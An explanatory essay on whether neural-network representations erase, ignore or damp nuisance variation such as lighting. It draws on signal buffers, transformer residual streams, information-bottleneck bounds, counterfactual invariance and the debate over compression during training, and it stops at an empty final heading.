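# Can learned internal representations shield later computation from irrelevant variation?

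## What would it mean for a representation to shield later computation?

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "mug" or "dog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic steps whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. A classifier that recognises a mug at noon should also recognise it at night under a desk lamp, even though almost every pixel value differs between the two photographs. The difference in lighting must therefore stop affecting the computation somewhere between the pixels and the label.

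The network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. A representation is the activations at one chosen point in the network, taken as a function of the input. Downstream computation is everything the network computes after that point. If r(x) is the representation of photograph x, and h is the downstream computation, the output is h(r(x)).

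When the task is to name the object, lighting is a nuisance, meaning a factor that changes the input but is irrelevant to the task. What counts as a nuisance depends on the task. For a network that estimates the time of day from the same photographs, the lighting is relevant and the mug is a nuisance.

Whether a representation can shield later computation from a nuisance such as lighting matters most to interpretability researchers, who try to understand how networks work internally. If lighting had no influence past layer 20, an explanation of the later layers could leave it out. Layer 20 would work like an interface between two pieces of software, where the second depends on the first only through messages of an agreed kind.

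### The signal buffer

Electronics has a similar problem and a standard solution. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture *The Digital Abstraction* begins with a system that carries a black-and-white picture as a voltage, from 0 V for black to 1 V for white, through a chain of blocks that either copy the voltage or invert it. With an even number of inverting blocks, the final picture should match the original, but it comes out blurred because each real block adds a small error. Later blocks can't repair the errors, since a slightly wrong voltage is a valid signal for a slightly different picture, so the errors accumulate as the chain gets longer.

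The remedy is to let the voltage stand for only two values, 0 and 1, and to hold each component's output to tighter bounds than its input. *Logic Levels*, a set of slides from the Milwaukee School of Engineering, gives an example for 3.3-volt circuits. A component that sends a 0 must emit no more than 0.4 V, while the component that receives it must treat anything below 0.8 V as a 0. For a 1, the sender must emit at least 2.4 V and the receiver must accept anything above 2.0 V. The 0.4 V gap in each case, called the noise margin, is how much interference the wire can pick up without corrupting the value. A signal buffer, the simplest component that follows these rules, outputs the same logical value it receives, but if 0.7 V goes in, 0.4 V or less comes out.

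A component that cleans its input this way pulls all the versions of a 0 together, but it must also push the 0s and 1s further apart, which may also matter for neural networks. As the buffer's input rises from 0.8 V to 2.0 V, its output must rise from at most 0.4 V to at least 2.4 V. The output changes by at least 2 V for a 1.2 V change in input, so the buffer must enlarge differences somewhere in that range. MIT OpenCourseWare concludes that purely linear devices cannot do this cleaning.

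*Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, carries the buffer over to trained systems. The post imagines two components in series, f₁ and f₂, which a training process adjusts until the pair as a whole sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. At the input, in the middle and at the output there is a set of acceptable voltages for each logical value b. Call these sets A₀(b), A₁(b) and A₂(b). The components keep to the contract if

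f₁(A₀(b)) ⊆ A₁(b) and f₂(A₁(b)) ⊆ A₂(b), for b = 0 and b = 1.

In words, each component must send every voltage acceptable at its input to a voltage acceptable at its output. The voltages that represent a bit value can fall in separate ranges. In the post's worked example, the input accepts 0 to 1.2 V as a 0 and 3.5 to 5 V as a 1, while the signal between the two components uses voltages below 0.5 V or above 4.6 V for a 0, and 2.6 to 3.8 V for a 1. An engineer could still build the second component from these intermediate ranges and the required output ranges, knowing nothing else about the first.

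The case that matters for shielding is a buffer, where the output set is stricter than the input set. For the classifier, the input set is every photograph of a mug in any light, and the output set is a small region of activations that all lead to the label "mug".

The post also conjectures that training will end up with sets for which the number of weight settings that satisfy the whole contract is close to its maximum. Once the sets are fixed, each component's weights can vary independently of the other's, so this number is the product of the number of settings that work for each component. A commenter objected that few weight settings will work for real tasks, because a network can always use spare capacity to memorise a little more data. Neither side offered an experiment, but the contract itself does not depend on who is right.

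A contract of this kind is hard to verify. In *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, Bagheri (2026) defines one for networks that exchange activations. The contract specifies a set of valid activations for each meaning. The sending network must produce a member of the set for every admissible input with that meaning, and the receiving network must give the right answer for every member, including those that no sender has yet produced. Bagheri trained networks separately, moved activations from one into another, and found substantial transfer when training had tied the activations to shared meanings. But as Bagheri points out, successful transfers do not establish that the networks satisfy the contract, because they test only the activations that the tested senders produced. Similarly, correct labels for photographs taken under ten thousand lamps are evidence about those photographs, but a guarantee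 for all lighting would require a proof.

### Whether a trained network has interfaces

Nobody designs interfaces into a trained network the way an engineer decides where buffers go. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, another LessWrong post, argues that an interface will still form wherever a network contains specialised parts, or modules, that depend on each other.

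The argument uses an analogy of a customer with resources and an artist who can make sculptures. To get a particular sculpture, the customer must send a message that picks it out from all the others, and the message must mean the same thing each time. The two can number the sculptures if there are only a few, but if there are far too many, they will describe a sculpture by its parts (how many figures, which expression on the first face), and each part of the description needs a fixed meaning too. The result is a data format. According to the post, two modules inside a network are in the same position, so they too will come to use a format. Anyone who deciphered it could then understand every message written in it and edit messages with predictable effects.

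The weak point is the assumption that modules exist. In the comments, a programmer who had spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, a component of the MySQL database, doubted that they do. One InnoDB function has more than 1,500 lines, refers to hundreds of variables, and runs in the inner loop of almost every query. The programmer argued that twenty years of optimisation had produced this function, and that optimisation favours the easiest hack available, which is usually to reuse an existing variable. By the same reasoning, a neural network would connect any neuron to any other that supplied useful information, unless its architecture prevented the connection. Large working systems could then have no clear module boundaries.

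Another commenter was not persuaded, pointing out that even 1,500 lines are a small part of the whole codebase. The function's own comments divide it into five phases, and dividing it at random lines would presumably be worse. Its conditions use perhaps four to eight terms each, out of hundreds of variables, whereas conditions in code with no modular structure would use a large share of them. The commenter granted that nobody yet has a good definition for identifying such structure in a program.

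I would not lean too heavily on either side of this exchange.

 People wrote MySQL, and people have reasons to keep code readable that a training process lacks.

Experiments on networks give more direct evidence. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on a set of cognitive tasks. They looked for separate parts of the network that support two unrelated tasks. In one task the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it judges which of two stimuli is stronger. Their score is high only if removing one part harms only the first task and removing the other harms only the second. In networks with the widely used tanh nonlinearity, the score was 0.00 when each part had to be a group of neurons. It rose to 0.37 when a part could be a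 subspace, a set of directions that each mix many neurons, and to 0.47 when the directions no longer had to be at right angles.

So a network can look like the MySQL function when examined neuron by neuron and still have separable parts. But this result doesn't establish an interface, because Saha and colleagues optimised their decomposition to find such subspaces, and a subspace that serves one task need not pass information in a stable format to anything else.

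### Erased, unread and damped

"Shielding" can mean several things. A nuisance is *erased* if nobody could recover it from the representation. It is *unread* if it is recoverable but does not affect later computation. A disturbance is *damped* if it shrinks as it passes through later layers, as excess voltage does in a buffer. Erasure depends only on the representation. Whether a nuisance is unread depends on both the representation and the later layers, and damping depends on how the later layers respond near a given set of activations.

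To see the difference in a toy example, suppose the representation consists of two numbers, s for the object's shape and b for the scene's brightness.

- If an earlier layer has replaced b with a constant, brightness is erased. The later layers may still magnify small errors in s, so erasing one nuisance does not make a network damp other disturbances.
- If b is present but the label depends only on s, brightness is unread. The network may even carry b at full size to its last layer, with no damping.
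- If ten later layers each halve b and the network then adds the remainder to its score for "mug", brightness is damped. A change in b arrives at 1/1,024 of its original size. It still moves the score a little, so brightness is not unread, and multiplying by 1,024 brings it back, so it is not erased either.

For someone interpreting the network, erasure is the most useful form of shielding. If the representation of the mug is identical in every light, then so is everything computed from it, including the output of any new layers that someone later trains on top. But a representation that is always zero erases lighting along with everything else, so erasure only helps if the representation is also sufficient, meaning that it keeps all the information the input holds about the task.

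When later layers don't read a nuisance such as lighting, an interpreter can leave it out of an explanation of those layers. But the activations still encode lighting, so the layers could start using it if someone retrains them or if an unusual photograph pushes the activations into a range where different neurons respond. With damping, a slightly inaccurate description of the activations may be good enough, because the inaccuracy fades in later layers. Damping only covers disturbances up to some size, though, and the change from daylight to a desk lamp may be far larger.

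One tool for telling these cases apart is a probe, a small model trained to predict some property, such as brightness, from a representation. If the probe succeeds, the information is available, but a later layer may or may not use it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a wide range of information in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length. They caution against concluding too much from the presence of information alone.

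An interchange intervention replaces part of a representation with the value that part takes on another input, then lets the computation continue. If the output changes, later computation depended on something that differs between the two values.

### Cuts and the ways around them

All of this assumes that the input can reach the later layers only through the representation. That holds if the representation is a *cut*, a set of activations that every path from input to output passes through. In a plain chain of layers, all the activations of any one layer form a cut. Many modern networks are not plain chains because they have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so let information bypass the layer.

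Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are built around such connections. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) writes the update at position i in two steps:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), and then new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ).

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the current and earlier positions. The second step, a small network called an MLP, works on one position at a time. Each step adds its result to what was already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. A direct path even runs from a token's initial vector to the output without going through any layer.

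The result one layer adds therefore does not by itself shield later layers from irrelevant variation. Even if layer 10 adds the same vector however a user words a question, information about the wording may still be in the residual stream, where layer 11 can use it.

The full residual stream, at all positions after a given layer, is a cut. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that a standard transformer's output is a deterministic function of this stream. To check this, they ran a small model on "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced its residual stream with the one from "What is the capital of Australia?". Making this swap at any of the model's 30 layers produced exactly the output distribution of the second question, with "Canberra" as the answer.

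The residual stream also determines the contents of an apparent second channel, the KV cache, where a model usually stores intermediate attention results for earlier tokens while generating text. In models with ordinary attention, Qasim and colleagues rebuilt the stored values from the residual stream with zero error. For layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, they also needed each token's position in the window. Without it, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, which is about chance. The cut must therefore include this position information.

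Replacing all the activations at a cut with those from another input always produces the other input's answer, so it cannot show what the later layers use or where a computation happens. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) notes that replacing even one position's whole residual vector also replaces whatever earlier layers had put there. Informative interventions replace only part of the cut, but information about the original input can then still reach later layers through the rest.

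In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) give a clear example using prompts that contain a story and a question about it, such as which city it takes place in. They replaced the residual stream at the last position only, with its value from a prompt with a different story and question. In Pythia-2.8b, a swap before layer 13 changed nothing, and a swap after layer 27 produced the other prompt's answer. After a swap around layers 15 and 16, the model answered the other prompt's question about the original story. The last position supplied the question, while attention retrieved the story from earlier positions, which the swap had not changed. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, covering 18 models, this mixed answer received at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives a correct answer.

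A researcher who looked only at the last position in those middle layers might find no trace of the story and wrongly conclude that the story no longer affected the answer.

The same experiment bears on the dispute about modules. Variengien and Winsor found a clean division between whole layers, with earlier layers processing the question and later ones retrieving the answer. The division was less clean among individual attention heads, the units that move information between positions. Which heads retrieved the answer varied with superficial details of the prompt, and one head contributed to naming the city only when the city was Cusco.

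## When does keeping less information make a representation invariant?

An engineer can design a representation that exactly erases some nuisances, such as the rotation of a photograph, but this isn't possible for most nuisances. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved that if a representation keeps all the input's information about the task, the number of additional bits it keeps about the input limits how much information it can contain about any nuisance.

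### Transformations that can be undone

Suppose the nuisance is the rotation of a square photograph by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Together with "do nothing", these rotations form a group, which is a set of transformations where applying one after another always gives a member of the set, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Write g·x for photograph x after transformation g. A representation f is invariant under the group if

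f(g·x) = f(x) for every photograph x and every g in the group.

The four rotated copies of a photograph make up its orbit, and an invariant f gives the same value for every copy in an orbit. Later layers that receive only f(x) therefore compute the same result for all four rotations.

Averaging over the group turns any function h into an invariant one. For the four rotations, let f(x) be the average of h over the four rotated copies of x. Rotating x only changes the order of the four terms, so the average stays the same. The largest of the four values is also invariant. *Visual Representations* (Soatto and Chiuso, 2014) interprets mean-pooling in image networks as an average over nearby transformations, and max-pooling as a maximum over a sample of them. Real pooling covers a limited range, so it usually gives low sensitivity to a shift rather than exact invariance.

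Averaging can destroy a lot of information. If h is the photograph itself and the group contains every rotation about the centre, the average is a pattern of concentric circles, from which nobody could reconstruct the original. Soatto and Chiuso point out that this may not matter, since a classifier doesn't need to reconstruct its input. But averaging may also remove information that the classifier does need, and invariance doesn't rule this out, since even a constant function is invariant and it can't distinguish any inputs.

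A maximal invariant, at the other extreme, is an invariant function that takes a different value on every orbit, so it discards only the position of x within its orbit. Any other invariant function can be computed from the maximal invariant alone, as *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) notes. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) gives two simple examples. The length of a vector is a maximal invariant for rotations, and the number of heads is one for reorderings of a series of coin flips. The full record of 1,000 fair flips takes 1,000 bits to store, while the number of heads takes about 6.

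A maximal invariant also keeps all the information an input carries about its label, if transforming the input changes neither how likely it is nor the probabilities of its labels. Bloem-Reddy and Teh (2019) prove this in *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks*.

### Occlusion and other nuisances that are not groups

If a hand covers the handle of a mug, no operation on the photograph brings the handle back. Covering something has no inverse, so it does not belong to a group. *Steps Toward a Theory of Visual Information* (Soatto, 2011) puts other common nuisances in the same class, including cast shadows, sensor noise and the rounding of brightness to a limited number of levels.

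For nuisances without inverses, Soatto describes a gap between the maximal invariant and the smallest function of the image that still allows the best possible decision. In general, no processing of an existing photograph can close this gap. A moving camera can do better, because going around the hand reveals the handle behind it and moving closer recovers detail lost to rounding.

One could instead search for the visible part of the object. But an image with a million pixels has 2^1,000,000 subsets of pixels that might be the visible ones. Soatto and Chiuso make the search manageable by considering only combinations of regular patches.

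Dubois and colleagues drop the requirement of a group. They start from an equivalence relation, which is any rule that sorts inputs into classes whose members count as the same. For example, all images with the same caption could form one class. This still doesn't handle occlusion, because if A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, then A must be equivalent to C. If covering part of a scene always gave an equivalent photograph, a photograph of a mug would be equivalent to one of a hand hiding it completely. A photograph of a dog hidden by the same hand would look identical, so the dog would be equivalent to the mug. Exact invariance to every degree of occlusion would therefore put all such objects in one class, and a classifier couldn't tell them apart.

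### Sufficient, minimal and invariant

The statistical version of invariance asks how much a representation reveals about a nuisance on average. It uses entropy, written H(y), which measures uncertainty about y in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and a choice among eight equally likely classes has 3. H(y|z) is the uncertainty about y that remains for someone who knows z. The difference is the mutual information

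I(z;y) = H(y) − H(y|z),

the number of bits that z reveals about y. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

Let x be the input, y the correct answer to the task and z the representation, which may include some random noise. Achille and Soatto use these definitions:

- z is *sufficient* if I(z;y) = I(x;y), so that it reveals as much about the task as the input does.
- z is *minimal* if it is sufficient and I(z;x) is as small as sufficiency allows.
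- n is a *nuisance* if it affects x and I(y;n) = 0, so that it is independent of the task.
- z is *invariant* to n if I(z;n) = 0.

Achille and Soatto reject the alternative of calling n a nuisance whenever it adds no information about y once x is known, because that definition is too weak. If a photograph x fully determines its label y, nothing else can add information about the label, so every variable would count as a nuisance, even the label itself.

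Under their definition, any input x with a discrete label y can be written as x = f(y, n), where n is a nuisance independent of y. To see why, imagine one catalogue of all mug photographs and another of all dog photographs, where each photograph fills a share of the pages that matches how often it occurs. The label determines the catalogue and n determines the page. This n covers everything apart from the label, including the lighting, the background and the shape of the mug. But it need not match any factor that a photographer would recognise, since page 40 of one catalogue may have nothing in common with page 40 of the other.

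To find a representation that is both sufficient and minimal, one can minimise the information bottleneck objective, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999:

H(y|z) + β I(z;x).

The first term is the uncertainty about the task that remains once z is known, and the second is β times the number of bits z keeps about the input. As β shrinks towards zero, this penalty becomes too small to justify losing any information about the task, but it still favours the sufficient representation that keeps the least information about the input.

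### The bound and its proof

Achille and Soatto's result is that if z is sufficient, and the nuisance n can affect z only through x, then

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

The right-hand side is the number of bits z contains about the input minus the number the input contains about the task. The proof takes four steps.

1. The label and the nuisance affect z only through x. By the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a signal cannot add information about its source, z reveals no more about the pair (y, n) than about x. So I(z;y,n) ≤ I(z;x).
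2. The information about the pair splits into two parts: I(z;y,n) = I(z;n) + I(z;y|n). The last term is what z reveals about y to someone who already knows n. Together with step 1, this gives I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(z;y|n).
3. Because y and n are independent, knowing n alone does not reduce the uncertainty about y, so I(z;y|n) = H(y) − H(y|z,n). Knowing n as well as z can only reduce the uncertainty that z leaves, so this is at least H(y) − H(y|z), which is I(z;y). Hence I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(z;y).
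4. Since z is sufficient, I(z;y) = I(x;y), and substituting this gives the bound.

The bound is also close to the truth for the worst nuisance. If n is the page number from the catalogues, then y and n together determine x, and step 1 becomes an equality. The result is

I(z;n) = I(z;x) − I(x;y) − ε, where 0 ≤ ε ≤ H(y|x).

If the input fully determines the label, H(y|x) and ε are both zero. All the surplus information is then about this nuisance, so a representation can be invariant to all nuisances only if it has no surplus.

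Using this result doesn't require a list of the nuisances. The lecture slides *Representation Learning and Information Bottleneck* (2019) present this as its appeal, since enforcing minimality is easy but enforcing invariance directly is difficult. In neuroscience, *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) proposes minimality as a test of which brain circuits represent the probabilities a task depends on. The usual tests vary a few known nuisances, and a test of sufficiency alone would accept a circuit that merely copies its input.

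### An example with three bits

Suppose the label y is a fair bit (mug or dog) and the nuisance n consists of two fair bits, n₁ for the lighting and n₂ for the background. All three bits are independent. The input x = (y, n₁, n₂) then holds 3 bits of information, 1 of which is about the label. Three sufficient representations of x compare as follows.

| Representation z | I(z;x) | Surplus, I(z;x) − I(x;y) | I(z;n) | Bottleneck objective |
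|---|---|---|---|---|
| x itself | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3β |
| y and n₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2β |
| y alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | β |

The surplus equals the nuisance information in every row, because x determines y and n is everything else in x.

The last column gives each representation's score under the bottleneck objective, where lower is better. A constant representation scores 1 because it keeps no information and leaves the whole bit of uncertainty about the label. The label alone has the lowest score for any β between 0 and 1, and the constant does for β above 1. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove that whenever the input determines the label, a copy of the label is optimal for every β between 0 and 1, so adjusting β does not produce a gradual trade-off between prediction and compression.

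They also note that the usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, corresponds to β = 0. All three representations in the table then score zero, so the loss does not explicitly favour the invariant one. Whether training favours it indirectly is an empirical question.

The example also shows why the representation must be sufficient. If z is n₁ alone, it reveals 1 bit about the nuisance, but I(z;x) − I(x;y) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the bound fails. In a second paper, *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017), Achille and Soatto state the bound for "any representation", which is too broad.

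The inequality at the end of step 3, I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(z;y), holds whether or not z is sufficient, so it can be used to correct the bound. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, call the task information that a representation loses, I(x;y) − I(z;y), its sufficiency deficit. Adding this deficit to the right-hand side of the original bound gives the step 3 inequality, which is valid for every z. For z = n₁, the deficit is 1 bit and the corrected bound is 1 bit, which equals I(z;n).

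Noisy labels cause a different problem. Suppose x is a fair bit and the recorded label y differs from it 10% of the time. A sufficient representation must preserve x because its two values require different predictions. Even the minimal one therefore keeps 1 bit about x, about 0.47 bits more than the roughly 0.53 bits x provides about y.

Some of that surplus can be information about a nuisance. Let n be a random integer from 1 to 10, independent of the label. If n is 1, x is always 0; if n is 10, x is always 1; otherwise, x equals the label. This rule produces the 10% disagreement, and x contains 0.2 bits of information about n. So even the smallest sufficient representation is not invariant to n. Achille and Soatto call such a representation "maximally insensitive", meaning that no sufficient representation contains less information about the nuisance.

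### Narrow layers and deep stacks

Achille and Soatto draw two conclusions about network design. The first concerns a chain of layers x → z₁ → z₂ with a bottleneck between z₁ and z₂, so that I(z₁;z₂) is smaller than I(z₁;x). If z₂ is still sufficient, then for every nuisance

I(z₂;n) ≤ I(z₁;z₂) − I(x;y).

This follows from the main bound, because z₂ cannot contain more information about x than about z₁. Suppose the task has eight equally likely classes, the input determines the class, and only 20 bits get from z₁ to z₂. The task needs 3 of those bits, which leaves at most 17 for any nuisance.

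Achille and Soatto mention pooling and dropout as ways to create a bottleneck. Pooling reduces the number of activations, and dropout adds noise by switching off random activations during training. But the number of activations matters only insofar as it limits the bits they carry. In principle, one real number with unlimited precision can encode a whole photograph, so a layer with few activations may not be narrow in the theorem's sense.

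The second conclusion concerns a longer chain x → z₁ → … → z_L. If the last layer is sufficient, it is at least as insensitive to nuisances as every earlier layer. The data processing inequality alone guarantees that nuisance information cannot increase along the chain, and sufficiency ensures that the task information is preserved. But nuisance information need not decrease. A stack of layers that only permute their activations would satisfy the theorem while preserving all the nuisance information in x.

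Achille and Soatto note that deeper networks are harder to train, so the last layer is not guaranteed to be sufficient. They also warn that skip connections can break the Markov chain of layers that the theorem assumes. In a transformer, the theorem therefore applies to the full residual stream but not to what individual layers add to it. The residual stream also has the same width after every layer, so its width alone creates no bottleneck.

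A layer that keeps too much information doesn't necessarily harm later layers. Tavakoli and Bose prove that if a fixed representation is sufficient, a compressor placed after it can reach the same best value of the bottleneck objective as an encoder designed from scratch, whatever penalty the objective puts on each bit kept. An early layer can therefore keep all the information about lighting, and a later layer can remove it without hurting performance on the task.

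### Independence is not shielding

In *A Separation Principle*, Achille and Soatto want invariant representations to be uninformative about a nuisance, but don't require them to stay constant when it changes. The three-bit example shows the difference. Let z = y XOR n₁, which is 1 if the label y and the lighting n₁ differ and 0 if they match. To someone who knows only n₁, z is a fair coin flip, so I(z;n₁) = 0. Knowing the background as well doesn't help predict z, so I(z;n) = 0 and z is invariant by the statistical definition. But if the lighting changes while the label stays fixed, z flips.

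A later layer that receives z alone will therefore respond to the lighting. If the label also reaches that layer by another route, such as a skip connection, the layer can recover the lighting exactly by computing z XOR y.

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define a stronger requirement that rules this out. Let x(n) be the input as it would have been with the nuisance set to n and everything else unchanged. Then f is counterfactually invariant if f(x(n)) = f(x(n′)) for all values n and n′. In one of their examples, replacing the name "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" in a film review should not change the predicted star rating. Counterfactual invariance implies certain statistical independence conditions, and whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label determines which ones. Satisfying those conditions does not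 guarantee counterfactual invariance.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use the same XOR construction to show that independence does not guarantee invariance. A binary output can depend on a binary nuisance in four ways: it is always 0, always 1, a copy of the nuisance, or its opposite. If half of all cases follow the copy rule and half follow the opposite rule, the output is independent of the nuisance but changes whenever the nuisance does. If half the cases are always 0 and half are always 1, the output is also independent of the nuisance, but it never changes. Records of nuisances and outputs look identical in the two situations. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions puts any lower limit on how often the output would stay the same if the nuisance changed.

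Their result concerns observational data. A researcher can also run a trained network on two versions of the same input, if both are available. Changing a name in a review to make a second version is easy, but changing the lighting in an existing photograph is harder.

Another remedy is to measure nuisance information with the label held fixed. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) requires I(z;n|y) = 0, which the XOR example fails because this quantity is 1 bit. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) derives a matching bound, I(z;n|c) ≤ I(z;x|c), where c is the label or a coarser grouping of labels. The right-hand side can exceed the nuisance information, since some of what z reveals about the input within a group may be relevant to the task.

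If z is sufficient for the label y and the input determines y, then z also determines y. XOR with the label therefore cannot hide a nuisance n, because y can be recovered from z and used to undo the XOR. In this case, I(z;n) and I(z;n|y) are equal.

But a representation can still depend on two nuisances in combination. Let z consist of y and n₁ XOR n₂. This z is sufficient, and it contains no information about the lighting alone or the background alone, even with the label held fixed, so a probe trained to predict either one would do no better than chance. Changing only the lighting still changes z, though, and a later layer could pass that change on to the output.

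The problem is detectable from the surplus information in z, which keeps 2 bits about an input that holds only 1 bit about the task. Almudévar and Ortega recommend measuring minimality directly, partly because checks on separate factors can miss their joint effect. They also note that nuisance labels are seldom available.

When the surplus is zero, z carries no information about the input beyond what the label gives, so its probabilities depend only on the label. If z also contains no random noise, it is identical for every photograph of a mug that can occur under the given distribution. The guarantee doesn't cover photographs taken under a lamp whose colour never occurs in that distribution.

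The guarantee also holds only for one task. A representation that keeps only y is useless for later working out the lighting. Dubois and colleagues calculate that serving every task that shares a given invariance requires the full entropy of the maximal invariant. For the 1,000 coin flips, that is about 6 bits, whereas determining only whether heads outnumber tails requires at most 1.

Finally, the theorem covers only nuisances that are independent of the label. If most of the dogs in a dataset stand on grass, any representation that identifies dogs also reveals something about grass, however few bits it keeps. Almudévar and Ortega's condition still makes sense here, because it requires only that the representation reveal nothing about the grass beyond what the label already reveals.

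## Do networks lose irrelevant information as they train?

The usual training loss for classifiers does not explicitly favour representations that discard irrelevant information. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that networks discard it anyway during a long second phase of training. Other researchers soon disputed this, and much of the dispute was about whether the study had measured mutual information at all.

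### A fitting phase and a compression phase

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on an artificial task. Each input has 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, giving 4,096 possible patterns. The label is a yes-or-no property that stays the same when the sphere rotates, so rotation is a nuisance. The patterns fall into 64 orbits, which are sets of patterns that can be rotated into one another. Identifying an orbit takes at most 6 bits, so a network could discard at least half of the input's 12 bits without losing any information about the label.

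The main network had seven layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each neuron before the last layer applied tanh, a function that rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, to a weighted sum. To estimate mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and replaced each neuron's output with the number of its bin. They then counted how often each combination of bin numbers in a layer occurred with each input and each label, and repeated the procedure for 50 networks with different random starting weights.

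During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Their estimated information about the input then fell for thousands of epochs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which calculates each change to the weights from a small random batch of examples. After about 350 epochs, the differences between batches were larger than the average change, and the weights moved almost at random.

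They believed this compression largely explains why deep networks avoid overfitting, which means doing well on the training examples but badly on new ones. But when they trained the network on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed a lot of information about the label, which complicates that explanation.

They expected larger networks to behave the same way. But on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they measured only the randomness of the weight changes, not the information in the layers.

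### Saturated neurons

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code and then replaced tanh with ReLU. ReLU, which is more common in practice, outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. In the ReLU layers, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression phase.

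They explained the difference using a single neuron that multiplies a normally distributed input x by a weight w and applies tanh. If w is tiny, every output is close to zero and lands in one of the two middle bins, so the bin number carries about 1 bit of information about x. At w = 1, the outputs spread almost evenly over the 30 bins, and the bin number carries about 4.9 bits. As w grows further, most outputs are close to −1 or 1, where tanh is flat, and the estimate falls back towards 1 bit. A tanh network whose weights grow from small to large will therefore appear to gain information and then lose it. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its positive outputs spread over more and more bins as w grows.

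Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposal that randomness in training causes compression. They removed the randomness by using the whole dataset for every weight update, and the tanh networks compressed just as before. Compression also did not guarantee good performance on new examples. A tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns compressed but still overfitted, while ReLU networks did well without compressing.

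The argument began while Saxe and colleagues' paper was under public review. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still found no compression in their own network.

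Another of their experiments bears more directly on shielding because it measured information about a known nuisance separately. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the correct answer and 70 were noise. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, even though information about the input as a whole kept rising. The fall happened while the network was still learning from the relevant inputs, not in a later phase. A plot of total information can therefore hide a loss of information about a nuisance.

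### Why the true value is infinite or constant

Suppose a neuron computes h = tanh(x). Since tanh always increases, anyone who knows h exactly can compute x = artanh(h). If x is a real number with unlimited digits, h contains infinitely many bits of information about it.

*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that the same thing happens in whole networks that are deterministic, meaning that they add no noise to their activations. If the input varies continuously and the activation function is tanh, sigmoid (a similar S-shaped function) or leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero), then I(z;x) is infinite in every hidden layer for almost every choice of weights. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) points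 out that making the layers narrower does not make I(z;x) finite, because arbitrarily fine variations in the activations can still carry the information.

With a finite set of inputs, the information a layer contains about the input is finite, but it hardly ever changes. A tanh network with almost any weights gives all 4,096 patterns different activations, so each layer contains log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits about the input throughout training. This amount can fall only if two patterns get exactly the same activations, which ReLU makes possible because it sends all negative numbers to zero.

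The curves that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted therefore cannot show the true mutual information of their tanh layers. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues recalculated such curves with smaller and smaller bins in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and the curves approached a flat line at 12 bits.

Even where mutual information is finite and changes, it doesn't depend on how a representation is arranged. Amjad and Geiger give an example in which inputs fall into four separate intervals that alternate between two classes. One network moves the classes to opposite sides of a threshold, and another leaves them interleaved. Both representations score the same on the bottleneck objective, but a later layer can separate the classes with a single threshold only in the first.

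Damping a nuisance also leaves mutual information unchanged, because shrinking a signal is reversible. Mutual information can therefore reveal that a nuisance has been erased, but not that it has been damped.

### What bins and noise measure

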